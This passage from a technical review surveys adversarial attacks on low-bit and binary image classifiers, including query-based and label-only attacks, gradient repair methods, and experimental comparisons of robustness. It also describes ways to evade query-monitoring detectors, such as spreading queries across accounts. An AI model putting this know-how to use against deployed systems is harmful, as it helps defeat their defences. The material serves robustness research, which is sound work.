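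The squares account for much of the reduction in queries. When the attack changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a separate random sign for every value, it needed a mean of 401 queries on ResNet-50, up from 73. A convolutional filter responds to a small patch of neighbouring pixels, so it reacts most strongly when the whole patch changes together. A 7 by 7 square contains 25 complete 3 by 3 patches, whereas the same 49 pixels scattered over the image would usually contain none.

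Square Attack also did well on several networks that masked their gradients, although none of them was quantized. One was a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks but tested with an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD with 100 random restarts left it with 36 per cent accuracy, Bandits with 32 per cent, and a single run of Square Attack's L2 version with 2.4 per cent. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to keep its logits small, Square Attack left 7.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 per cent for one run of PGD. PGD with 100 restarts left only 1.7 per cent, so a comparison-based attack isn't always the strongest against a masked gradient.

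The low averages come from undefended networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the digit classifier under the L∞ limit used in its training, allowing up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of up to 20,000 each. The classifier kept 88.25 per cent accuracy, close to the 88.13 per cent it kept under the best attack with full access.

### Why flat stretches hinder Square Attack less

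Square Attack moves pixel values much further than the probes used to estimate a slope. When the perturbation to a pixel value changes sign, the value moves by 2ε. With ε = 0.03, that is 0.06, which is six times SPSA's usual probe size and 600 times ZOO's.

Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate for a 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, a 7 by 7 square early in the attack pushes more than 300 activations across a threshold, even though about half the values in the square already have the chosen sign. A single-pixel change late in the attack pushes about 40 across, compared with 0.14 for a pair of ZOO queries.

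A sudden jump in the score harms Square Attack less than it harms ZOO, because Square Attack checks only whether the score improved, and it tests the same change that it would keep.

Flat stretches can still stop the attack. In the two-pixel cat-and-dog network, the answer changes to "dog" when the average passes 0.5. Suppose the original input is (0.48, 0.50), each pixel can change by at most 0.03, and the attack begins by lowering both pixels as far as allowed, so that the average is 0.46. Raising either pixel to its upper limit brings the average to 0.49, which rounds to the same value as before. The score doesn't improve, so the attack undoes the change. Raising both pixels would bring the average to 0.52 and change the answer, but the attack never reaches that point if it changes only one pixel at a time.

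A rule that also accepts ties would let the search drift across the flat stretch. Exact ties should be rare in a large network with an unrounded last layer, because thousands of activations affect the score. They become common if the device rounds the scores it reports. Rounding the image causes less trouble, because if ε is a whole number of pixel levels, such as 8/255, every value the L∞ attack tries is also a whole level.

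### Boundary Attack: walking along the boundary by label

With label-only access, small probes near the original picture usually reveal nothing. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced, therefore starts on the other side of the class boundary and works back towards the original:

1. Start from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise or a picture of something else.
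2. Propose a random sideways move that keeps roughly the same distance from the original, followed by a small move towards it.
3. Query the label. Keep the new image if the network still misclassifies it, and otherwise go back.
4. Lengthen the moves when most proposals succeed and shorten them when most fail.

The network misclassifies the current image from the start, and the search only reduces that image's distance to the original. Calculating adversarial accuracy therefore requires a threshold on that distance, as with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

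In the paper's tests on standard vision tasks, the attack found changes about as small as those found by gradient-based attacks. Its main drawback is that it needs many queries, since each answer gives only one bit of information and many proposals fail.

An attacker who sees only labels gets an output that is constant except where the label changes, even if the network's scores are smooth. Label-only attacks must therefore handle flat regions on ordinary networks too. Rounding the activations doesn't introduce a new kind of obstacle for them, though it can change the shape of the decision boundary.

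### HopSkipJump and GeoDA: measuring the boundary

HopSkipJump also needs only labels but uses them to estimate which way the boundary faces. CleverHans describes each round as three operations:

1. A binary search between the current misclassified image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary.
2. Random probes around that point estimate the boundary's direction. The attack adds up the probe directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead to the correct one.
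3. A step in the estimated direction moves the image further into the misclassified region. The attack halves the step until the network gets the result wrong, and the next round's binary search then brings the image back towards the original.

The cat-and-dog network shows why this works on a staircase. At (0.48, 0.50), a small probe gives a slope of zero, but a binary search between this input and a "dog" input such as (0.9, 0.9) still finds the point where the average is 0.5, because the two ends have different labels. Around that point, a probe is labelled "dog" if it raises the average and "cat" if it lowers it. Combining these probes gives the direction the attack needs, which raises both pixels equally.

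With CleverHans' default precision for L2 attacks, the binary search takes only about 18 labels on a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating the direction takes most of the budget. The default attack has 64 rounds. The first uses 100 probes, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. The total is about 34,500 labels, or 2.7 times the largest SPSA budget of Bernhard and colleagues. According to the library's documentation, HopSkipJump still needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack.

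Rounded activations can cause the second operation to give a misleading direction. If a network rounds all its first-layer activations, its output can change only where at least one of them crosses a threshold. Each small piece of the class boundary, except at corners, therefore lies on a threshold of a single first-layer neuron. With 3 by 3 pixel filters, that neuron depends on only 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A very small probe measures only this piece, so the direction it finds involves at most 27 values and may be quite different from the direction the boundary faces as a whole.

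HopSkipJump's probes are normally very small. After the first round of an L2 attack, their length is the remaining distance divided by the number of inputs. At a distance of 1, each of the 3,072 values moves by about 0.000006, much less than in ZOO. A wider probe would cross more thresholds and average over more pieces of the boundary, much as it does in SPSA. It would also be necessary on a device that accepts only whole pixel levels, because rounding would erase the default probe.

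GeoDA, another label-only attack, assumes that the boundary near the original image is almost a plane. It finds a boundary point, estimates the plane's direction from the labels of random probes, and then moves from the original image straight towards the estimated plane until the label changes. If the boundary were a plane and the direction were exact, this would reach the nearest adversarial example at once. In practice the attack repeats the procedure from the new boundary point. On a coarsely quantized network the assumption fails at very small distances, where the boundary consists of many separate pieces, but it may still hold over the distance the attack has to travel.

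Newer label-only attacks try to use fewer binary searches. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original image. If the network misclassifies only one of the two test images, the attack treats that image's direction as reaching the boundary sooner. It tests at the median distance to the boundary, where the two results are most likely to differ. If a share q of directions have crossed the boundary at a given distance, two independent directions give different results with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at one half when q is one half. In tests on six ImageNet networks, *ADBA* outperformed four leading label-only attacks.

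The comparison assumes that once a direction crosses the decision boundary, the label stays wrong farther along it. This assumption may fail more often for a quantized network, because a later jump in its output can restore the correct label.

### Query limits and detectors

A query limit rules out some attacks. If a service allows 10,000 queries, an attacker can't complete even one SPSA step with 8,192 directions, which takes 16,384 queries. With the smaller setting used by Bernhard and colleagues, the attacker could complete 78 of the 100 steps. Square Attack would use, on average, less than 2 per cent of the 10,000 queries against an undefended ImageNet network. An evaluation that stops at 10,000 queries therefore provides little evidence about resistance to SPSA with large batches, but rather more about resistance to Square Attack.

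Slow networks also limit how many queries an attacker can make. Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image with a second network before classifying it. SPSA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75 to 10 per cent, but each query took so much computation that they tested only 100 images instead of the usual 1,000. They warn that an attack using more computation might find more adversarial examples. On a microcontroller that needs a tenth of a second per image, 1,638,400 queries would take about 45 hours for one image, and 12,800 would take 21 minutes.

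A service can also look for the many nearly identical images that such attacks send, since ordinary users rarely send thousands of them. The two images in an SPSA pair differ by at most about five levels per value, and those in a ZOO pair differ in a single value. A detector can store a short fingerprint of each recent query and block an account that sends too many close matches. The attacker's budget then depends on how many similar queries an account can send before it is blocked, which may be far fewer than the service's overall limit.

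Adaptive attackers have broken several proposed detectors. Some spread queries over many accounts, or alter each picture in ways that change its fingerprint but barely affect the classification. Others first test how different two pictures must be to escape detection, then choose their probes and steps accordingly. These methods can require extra queries, and very wide probes make the slope estimates less accurate. On a quantized network, however, the attacker may need wide probes anyway, so a detector that catches only the smallest changes would hinder the attack little.

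Randomising the model's answers is another way to increase the number of queries an attack needs. The gradient-confusion defence, which switches between two nearly identical functions, relies on the attacker dividing by a small probe size. Square Attack doesn't divide, so the gap between the functions should mislead it only when that gap is larger than the true change in the margin. This is more likely late in the attack, when the squares are small. The switching should affect a label-only attack only at inputs where the two functions predict different classes, but those inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where HopSkipJump and GeoDA send most of their queries.

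## Experiments on networks with one to four bits

Researchers first tested very coarse rounding in the hope that it would protect networks. Their low-bit networks kept more accuracy under attack, but in the same papers transferred attacks sometimes succeeded where direct ones failed, a common sign of gradient masking. Bernhard and colleagues then compared gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on networks with one to four bits, and later groups repeated parts of the comparison on other binary networks.

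### Early claims that low precision protects

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and rounded the weights and activations of the hidden layers to −1 or 1. They also trained a scaled version, in which a small learned factor shrinks the enlarged signals that binary weights produce. The full-precision, plain binary and scaled binary networks all classified about 98 or 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly.

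They attacked each network with FGSM at ε = 0.3, once directly and once with examples from a surrogate that they had trained to imitate it. Their largest networks had these accuracies:

| network | direct FGSM | transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| full precision | 17% | 73% |
| plain binary | 78% | 39% |
| scaled binary | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looked far more robust than the full-precision one under direct attack, but far less robust under transferred attack. Both attacks had the same limit, so the direct attack missed adversarial examples for at least 39 per cent of the images. When scaling brought the logits back to a normal size, the advantage under direct attack disappeared. Galloway and colleagues recognised this as gradient masking. They also suspected a second kind, caused by the jagged gradients of binary networks, and thought it harder to overcome.

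Their case for binary networks relied more on a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. After 1,000 steps, a plain binary network kept 19 per cent accuracy and a network with one randomly rounded layer kept 38 per cent, while the full-precision networks had reached zero much earlier. But this attack has no limit on distortion, so the remaining accuracy comes from failed searches. On CIFAR-10, the transferred attack left 20 or 21 per cent accuracy on the scaled binary networks and 22 or 23 per cent on the full-precision ones.

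To defend against adversarial examples, Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018, *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*) rounded the activations of a ResNet-18 to one, two or three bits, let training adjust the rounding thresholds, and trained the network on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 81.75 per cent of 200 images when the activations had full precision, and on none at any of the three bit widths. Rakin and colleagues counted this as a successful defence, but they attributed it to rounding, which kept ZOO from approximating the gradient. If so, adversarial examples may still have existed that ZOO failed to find.

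Their other results suggest that the gradients were masked. On the one-bit network, direct PGD left 77.6 per cent accuracy, but examples transferred from a full-precision VGG-16 left 49.2 per cent. They don't give the perturbation limit of the transferred attack, so a larger limit may explain part of the gap. The attack can't have been overwhelming, though, because VGG-16 itself kept 45 per cent accuracy under it. FGSM also did slightly better than PGD on all three low-bit networks, whereas PGD was stronger on the full-precision network, as expected of an attack that takes more steps.

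Rakin and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks with fixed rounding thresholds and no adversarial training. It succeeded on every image at every bit width, so rounding did not remove adversarial examples. The average L2 distortion rose from 0.12 at full precision to 0.55 at one bit, so rounding made them either more distant from the original images or harder to find.

### Five attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

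For each of the two datasets, Bernhard and colleagues trained nine versions of one design: a full-precision network, four with rounded weights only, and four with rounded weights and activations. The design stacks six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They attacked the networks with these settings:

- FGSM took a single step of 0.03.
- BIM took 100 steps of 0.0003, with an L∞ limit of 0.03.
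- SPSA took up to 100 steps with the same limit, a probe size of 0.01 and an Adam step size of 0.01.
- Carlini-Wagner and ZOO ran for 100 steps, with ten search steps for the constant c and no limit on distortion.

All attacks except FGSM used 1,000 random test images, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the fully quantized networks had these accuracies:

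| attack | full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 76% | 73% |

On SVHN they had these:

| attack | full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
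|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 89% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| FGSM | 29% | 78% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| BIM | 5% | 79% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| SPSA | 1% | 40% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 82% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

Rounding only the weights gave no protection. Accuracy on these networks was at most 11 per cent under BIM, 6 per cent under Carlini-Wagner and 4 per cent under SPSA. ZOO reduced it to zero and failed only against networks with rounded activations.

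ZOO's figures may not be comparable with the others. In the transfer tests, Bernhard and colleagues report accuracies of 100 per cent under ZOO for networks that classify fewer than 90 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ZOO rows therefore probably count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If so, ZOO succeeded on 17 per cent of those images for the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, and the four-point difference between the network's accuracy on unaltered images and its reported accuracy under ZOO understates the attack's effect.

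### Why SPSA beat BIM at one bit

SPSA had a large advantage over BIM only on the one-bit networks, where it led by 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 39 on SVHN. At two to four bits the two attacks were within 11 points of each other, and BIM was slightly ahead on the two-bit SVHN network. SPSA also beat BIM by seven points on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, which has no rounding to hide the gradient, so a gap of that size is not evidence of masking.

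BIM's failure at one bit looks like gradient masking. Its 100 steps achieved no more than FGSM's single step. FGSM also worked better against the one-bit network when it used the full-precision network's gradients. This left accuracy at 58 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 63 per cent on SVHN, compared with 66 and 78 per cent when it used the one-bit network's own gradients.

But BIM and SPSA also differed in step size and loss function. BIM's 100 steps of 0.0003 add up to exactly the limit of 0.03, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the early steps go the wrong way, BIM has too few left to correct them fully. SPSA's steps are about 0.01, so six of them can move a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. SPSA also uses the margin loss, while BIM uses cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks when a network is very confident. A fairer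 test would give BIM larger steps and the margin loss.

Carlini-Wagner comes close to that test. It uses the margin and takes its gradient from the straight-through estimator. It cut the one-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 11 per cent, so the estimator's gradient was evidently good enough to find misclassified images. However, the largest change to any pixel value in these images averaged 0.08, and many of them would have counted as failures under SPSA's limit of 0.03. The average L2 norm of the changes was 0.78, less than SPSA's 1.31, because Carlini-Wagner concentrated larger changes in fewer pixel values.

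The one-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 16 per cent accuracy under SPSA, which could mean that the network is robust or that the search was too small. On SVHN, accuracy under SPSA fell from 40 to 14, 7 and 4 per cent as the bit width rose from one to four, which fits either explanation. The most direct test would be to repeat the attack with ten or a hundred times as many directions.

### Transfer between bit widths

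An attacker who can't query the target may attack another version of the network instead. Bernhard and colleagues made BIM examples on one network and tried them on another. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images each fully quantized or full-precision network still classified correctly. The diagonal shows direct attacks, where the examples were made and tried on the same network.

| examples made on | full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
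|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full precision | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 1 bit | 88% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 bits | 30% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 38% | 67% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 bits | 32% | 69% | 26% | 42% | 6% |

Transfer to the one-bit network was very poor, as Bernhard and colleagues say, but their description seems too strong for the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks. An attacker with only the full-precision network could still make these networks misclassify 57 to 70 per cent of the images they had classified correctly. On SVHN, the same attack was less effective and left them with 53 to 55 per cent accuracy. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred better on SVHN, leaving 23 to 27 per cent accuracy, but Bernhard and colleagues had tuned them to fool the source network by a clear margin, which made the changes to the images larger.

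The one-bit row provides little evidence about transfer, because most BIM examples made on that network failed to fool the network itself and so were unlikely to fool others.

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for weak transfer. First, rounding can cancel an adversarial change, because a shift that moves an activation across a threshold in one network may not move it across any threshold in another. Second, the networks' gradients point in different directions. The team measured the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of different networks and found values fairly close to zero, with the fully binarized network closest.

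An attack such as SPSA can still succeed when the cosine is small, because its random errors partly cancel over many steps. A surrogate's errors, however, are likely to persist from step to step, so taking more steps probably won't remove them.

It isn't clear that rounding caused the misalignment. Networks trained separately can have different gradients even at full precision, and Bernhard and colleagues did not compare two full-precision networks as a control. BIM examples from the full-precision network reduced accuracy to between 27 and 33 per cent on networks with only their weights quantized, about the same as on the fully quantized networks with two to four bits. Rounding the activations therefore did little to hinder transfer at those bit widths.

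Bernhard and colleagues tried to use weak transfer as a defence by combining the full-precision network with the four fully quantized ones. On CIFAR-10, the combined system classified an image only when at least four of the five networks agreed. It classified 87 per cent of unaltered test images, 90 per cent of them correctly. It rejected or correctly classified 60 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner examples made from the full-precision network. On SVHN, where all five networks had to agree, the figure was more than 80 per cent. Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

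### Later tests on binary networks

The closest later replication reversed the one-bit result. In *ARBiBench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a full-precision ResNet-18 and seven binary versions of it, each with a different binarization method. One version used the same method as Bernhard and colleagues' fully binarized network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, PGD reduced this version's accuracy to 2.8 per cent of its value on unaltered images, while SPSA reduced it to 54.6 per cent of that value.

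SPSA was therefore much weaker than a gradient-based attack on a network of the same type, with the same limit and a similar number of queries. This is probably because of how Zhao and colleagues set up the attack. Their SPSA also left the full-precision network with 58 per cent accuracy, whereas Bernhard and colleagues' SPSA had reduced theirs to zero. Because Zhao and colleagues' attack failed even against an ordinary network, it can't show whether a quantized network masks its gradient.

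PGD's success against one-bit networks probably has more to do with their design. Before Gupta and Ajanthan repaired PGD's gradients, the same attack left a fully binary ResNet-18 with 9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a fully binary VGG-16 with 78 per cent. A ResNet has shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers, while VGG-16 stacks its layers one after another, as Bernhard and colleagues' networks do.

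Zhao and colleagues also ran other attacks that use only queries. NATTACK resembles NES. It looks for a Gaussian distribution around the image whose samples are likely to be adversarial. The Evolutionary attack needs only labels. At ε = 0.03, the networks kept these shares of their original accuracy:

| attack | queries | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, seven binary networks | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, seven binary networks |
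|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 10,000 | 58% | 51–58% | 32% | 48–58% |
| NATTACK | 10,000 | 7% | 1–16% | 0.3% | 1–5% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 18% | 17–28% | 0.1% | 1–10% |
| Boundary Attack | 10,000 | 64% | 68–75% | 79% | 67–72% |
| Evolutionary | 10,000 | 38% | 79–82% | 49% | 79–84% |

The binary networks have almost no robustness at ε = 0.03. At this limit, PGD reduced their accuracy to 5 per cent or less on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that binary networks are more robust to attacks that use only queries, but the label-only attacks mostly failed to find adversarial examples that PGD could find. Their results therefore measure how hard it is to find these examples using only labels, which matters in practice if an attacker has only labels and 10,000 queries.

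With 10,000 queries, NATTACK reduced accuracy to 1.3 per cent on the CIFAR-10 network that used the same binarization method as Bernhard and colleagues. Most of the 16 per cent accuracy that remained in their experiment was therefore probably due to SPSA missing adversarial examples, although this is not certain because the network designs differed.

On ImageNet, at a much smaller limit of 0.003, the binary networks kept 6 to 26 per cent of their accuracy under PGD, while the full-precision network kept 2.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues looked for the reason by training networks on ten ImageNet classes. The full-precision network was more robust when trained on 6,000 images per class, but the binary network was more robust with 1,200. Making both networks much narrower also favoured the binary one. These tests used only PGD, so they don't rule out stronger gradient masking in the binary networks.

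The earlier study *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) also found query attacks less effective against binary networks. It used GenAttack, which improves a small population of perturbations by selection and random mutation. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, the attack ran for 200 generations of six images, or about 1,200 queries per image. It lowered the accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-18 from 69 to 16 per cent and that of its binary XNOR-Net version from 49 to 13 per cent. With this many queries, it produced the intended wrong class on 14.5 per cent of images for the full-precision network but only 0.6 per cent for the binary one.

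Both groups suggest that a binary network's output depends on smaller regions of the picture, which a query attack is less likely to alter. Vemparala and colleagues also attribute some of the resistance to the rounding itself. Small regions alone don't explain why NATTACK was more effective on five of Zhao and colleagues' seven binary CIFAR-10 networks than on the full-precision one. In Vemparala and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Carlini-Wagner quickly broke every network, binary or not.

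Zhao and colleagues' transfer results also differ from Bernhard and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from the binary networks transferred well to one another and to the full-precision network, but examples from the full-precision network transferred poorly to the binary ones. The attacks on the binary networks were effective this time, which may be why the examples they produced also worked on other networks.

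### Work from 2025 and 2026

Few recent papers repeat the comparison between backpropagation, SPSA and ZOO on low-bit networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested networks with 2 to 8 bits and found that the 2- and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than full-precision ones under small pixel changes but lost accuracy faster as the changes grew. The paper attributes part of the early advantage to distorted gradients. Adversarial patches, which heavily change a small area of the picture, remained effective when transferred from a 32-bit network to 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions. Rounding should cancel a faint change spread over the picture more easily than a large change within a patch.

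More recent work concerns spiking networks, whose neurons send binary pulses over a series of time steps. These pulses have no usable slope, so training substitutes a smooth one, much like a straight-through estimator. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same substitute slope as in training can make a network seem more robust than it is. The paper's attacks use several slopes in turn until one succeeds, and its evaluation also includes Square Attack with various query limits.

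*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes a different source of misleading gradients. Some local learning methods send errors back through random matrices instead of the network's own weights, and an attack that follows those errors can fail. The paper proposes computing the gradient by backpropagation on a surrogate instead.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) combines gradients with finite differences on binary inputs. The attack uses the gradient to select promising inputs, then measures the effect of flipping each one before deciding whether to keep the flip. A binary input can only flip between 0 and 1, so each probe is as large as the change the attack would make. This avoids ZOO's problem of probes too small to have any effect.

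Some recent evidence against gradient masking is weak. Networks trained with *MPD-SGR* (2025), a method for spiking networks, did worse under direct attacks than under transferred ones, and the paper cites this as evidence that their robustness doesn't come from misleading gradients. But transferred attacks can also be weak because the surrogate model is a poor match for the target. The paper's other gradient-free test used random noise, which doesn't search for adversarial examples.

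*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also compared SPSA directly with PGD, but mainly on kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and not on neural networks with low bit widths. It found signs of gradient masking in one kernel method. It used only 16 samples per gradient estimate, so SPSA's weakness against the other models is modest evidence that they don't mask gradients.

For language models on small devices, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) repeats the argument that heavy quantization hides gradients without removing vulnerabilities. It adds that adversarial examples made on a full-precision surrogate often succeed more against quantized targets than against unquantized ones. Zhao and colleagues' results for binary image classifiers suggest the opposite. Their experiments and those of Bernhard and colleagues used convolutional networks, so the transfer results and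 the contrast between SPSA and ZOO may not hold for low-bit transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

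## Other ways round the missing gradient

SPSA found adversarial examples on one-bit networks that attacks using ordinary backpropagation had missed, but an attacker may not need SPSA. Someone with full access to the network can repair the gradient, and someone who can't query the target at all may succeed by attacking a surrogate. Either approach can take far less work than making thousands of queries per image.

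### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues call their repair backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker picks a smooth function g that stays close to the rounding function, then repeats three operations:

1. Run the true network forwards, rounding included, and store the activations and the loss.
2. Run backpropagation, using the slope of g wherever it meets a rounding operation.
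3. Move the input in the resulting direction.

The straight-through estimator is the special case g(x) = x, and other choices of g can succeed where it fails. In the earlier example with the score Q(x, 2) − 2·Q(x − 0.16, 2) + 1/6, an attacker at x = 0.49 must raise x, but the straight-through slope is −1. If g is instead the staircase blurred with Gaussian noise 0.2 rounding steps wide, the first neuron, just below a threshold, has a slope of 1.97, and the second, in the middle of a flat stretch, has a slope of 0.18. The total is 1.97 − 2 × 0.18, or about 1.6, which has the right sign. SPSA needs queries to find out which neurons are close to a threshold, while an attacker with full access can see this from the activations.

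An attacker who also used g in the forward pass would be attacking a different network. With g(x) = x, lowering x to 0.46 makes the unrounded score positive, so the attacker would stop and record a success while the real network still gave the original answer. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

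Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that rounds the input. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An earlier attack designed for these codes had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50 per cent at ε = 0.031. BPDA, with a ramp in place of each jump, reduced it to 1 per cent at about half that ε. When the defence also included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80 to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent achieved by adversarial training alone.

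BPDA also reduced accuracy on PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence, to 9 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent SPSA had left. The two tests were not identical, because Athalye and colleagues rebuilt the defence with a newer image model, but SPSA had no visible advantage.

### Rescaling the logits of one-bit networks

A stand-in restores the slope that rounding removes, but the gradient can still vanish elsewhere. Gupta and Ajanthan studied this in one-bit networks on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8 levels out of 255. The last column gives the result after their repair:

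| network | unaltered images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, one-bit weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, one-bit weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, one-bit weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0% |
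| VGG-16, one-bit weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.01% |

Before attempting a repair, Gupta and Ajanthan checked whether the binary networks were masking their gradients. PGD did not improve with more steps, although an iterative attack should. Adversarial examples made on a full-precision counterpart fooled the binary network more often than those made by running PGD on it directly. (The paper calls this a black-box attack, but it is a transfer attack, which sends no queries to the target.) Raising the perturbation limit did improve PGD, as it would without masking. Gupta and Ajanthan attributed this to the random starting point, which can be further from the original image when the limit is larger, and still concluded that the gradients were masked.

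They attribute the problem to signals passing badly through the trained networks. The input gradient contains the error signal p − y and the Jacobian ∂Z/∂x, the table of the logits' slopes. The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small changes in different directions, and signals pass well when these factors are close to 1. In the ResNet-18 networks, the singular values averaged 8 at full precision and 35 with one-bit weights. Large singular values tend to drive the logits apart, which saturates the softmax.

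In the network with one-bit weights, between 21 and 37 per cent of the gradient entries must have been exactly zero. A vector of 3,072 signs without zeros has an L2 length of 55.4, but the average in this network was 43.9. The share of zeros is 21 per cent if some images had all-zero gradients and the rest had no zeros, and 37 per cent if every image had the same share.

The repair multiplies all the logits by one positive number β before the softmax. Every prediction stays the same, but the gradient becomes

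∂J/∂x = (p(β) − y) · β · (∂Z/∂x)

In the earlier example of two classes with a lead of 20, setting β = 0.1 cuts the lead to 2 and raises the error signal from about two billionths to 0.12. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but it is still nearly six million times larger than before. If β is too small, however, this multiplication shrinks the gradient towards zero.

Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The first takes the inverse of the average singular value, measured on 100 test images, and lowers it if the correct class would otherwise have a probability above 0.99. For ten classes, keeping β below 6.8 divided by the gap between the highest and lowest logits prevents this. The second tries 100 values of β for each image and takes the one that makes the loss's second derivatives largest. They reason that a gradient can't have vanished if it changes when the input changes slightly.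 Generating an FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without either method, 0.016 with the first and 0.093 with the second.

PGD alone left between 9 and 47 per cent accuracy on five architectures with one-bit weights. After either method of repairing the gradients, it left none on those five and less than half a per cent on four fully binary architectures. An adversarially trained network with one-bit weights kept 41 per cent before and after the repair, so better gradients barely affected the robustness that came from adversarial training.

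Rescaling can't restore a slope that rounding has removed, so the fully binary networks still needed a straight-through estimator. Zeros in the gradient don't explain every failure, since the fully binary ResNet-18 had practically none before rescaling. Rescaling may have helped that network because, with more than two classes, β also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient's direction.

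Changing the loss can have a similar effect. On the fully binary VGG-16, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses a loss based on differences between logits reduced accuracy to 0.4 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under plain PGD. Much of SPSA's 50-point lead over BIM on Bernhard and colleagues' one-bit network may therefore have come from its margin loss rather than from avoiding backpropagation.

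Gupta and Ajanthan ran Square Attack but not SPSA. Square Attack left the fully binary VGG-16 with 17 per cent accuracy and the fully binary ResNet-18 with 21 per cent, so attacking with the repaired gradient was clearly more effective on these networks.

### Searching for activations with integer programming

Khalil and colleagues avoid gradients altogether by describing the binary network to an integer-programming solver. Such a solver optimises a linear score under linear constraints when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns here are the pixel changes, each between −ε and ε, and for every hidden neuron its weighted sum a and a switch h, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Two inequalities link the switch to the sum:

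a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h)

L and U are the lowest and highest values that a can take. The first inequality forces a to be zero or less when h is 0, and the second forces it to be zero or more when h is 1. The solver maximises the logit of a chosen wrong class minus that of the current prediction. If the maximum is negative, this proves that the network has no adversarial example for that class within the limit, which neither PGD nor SPSA can prove.

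Solvers first let the switches take fractional values, which gives an easier problem and an upper bound on the answer, and then fix switches one after another. For these networks the bound is very loose, and Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, give this as the reason the standard formulation is often hard to solve. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs of −1 or 1 has L = −100 and U = 100. If its sum is 1, the switch should be 1, but the inequalities allow any value from 0.01 upwards. In the easier problem, the neuron can therefore be almost off, and the error carries into later layers.

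At ε = 0.01, Khalil and colleagues' solver took an average of 27 seconds on a network with two layers of 100 neurons. Doubling the width raised this to 777 seconds, and at larger values of ε most runs reached the 30-minute time limit. These networks have 200 and 400 switches, while the first layer of Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network alone would need 131,072.

To attack larger networks, Khalil and colleagues split the problem by layer. Their IProp attack works out which activation values in the last hidden layer would favour the wrong class, and picks a few activations to flip. It uses the solver to find activations in the previous layer that would produce those changes, and repeats this back to the pixels. Then it runs the true network on the new input and keeps the change only if the score has improved. In networks with up to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, each layer's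 problem took a few seconds to solve.

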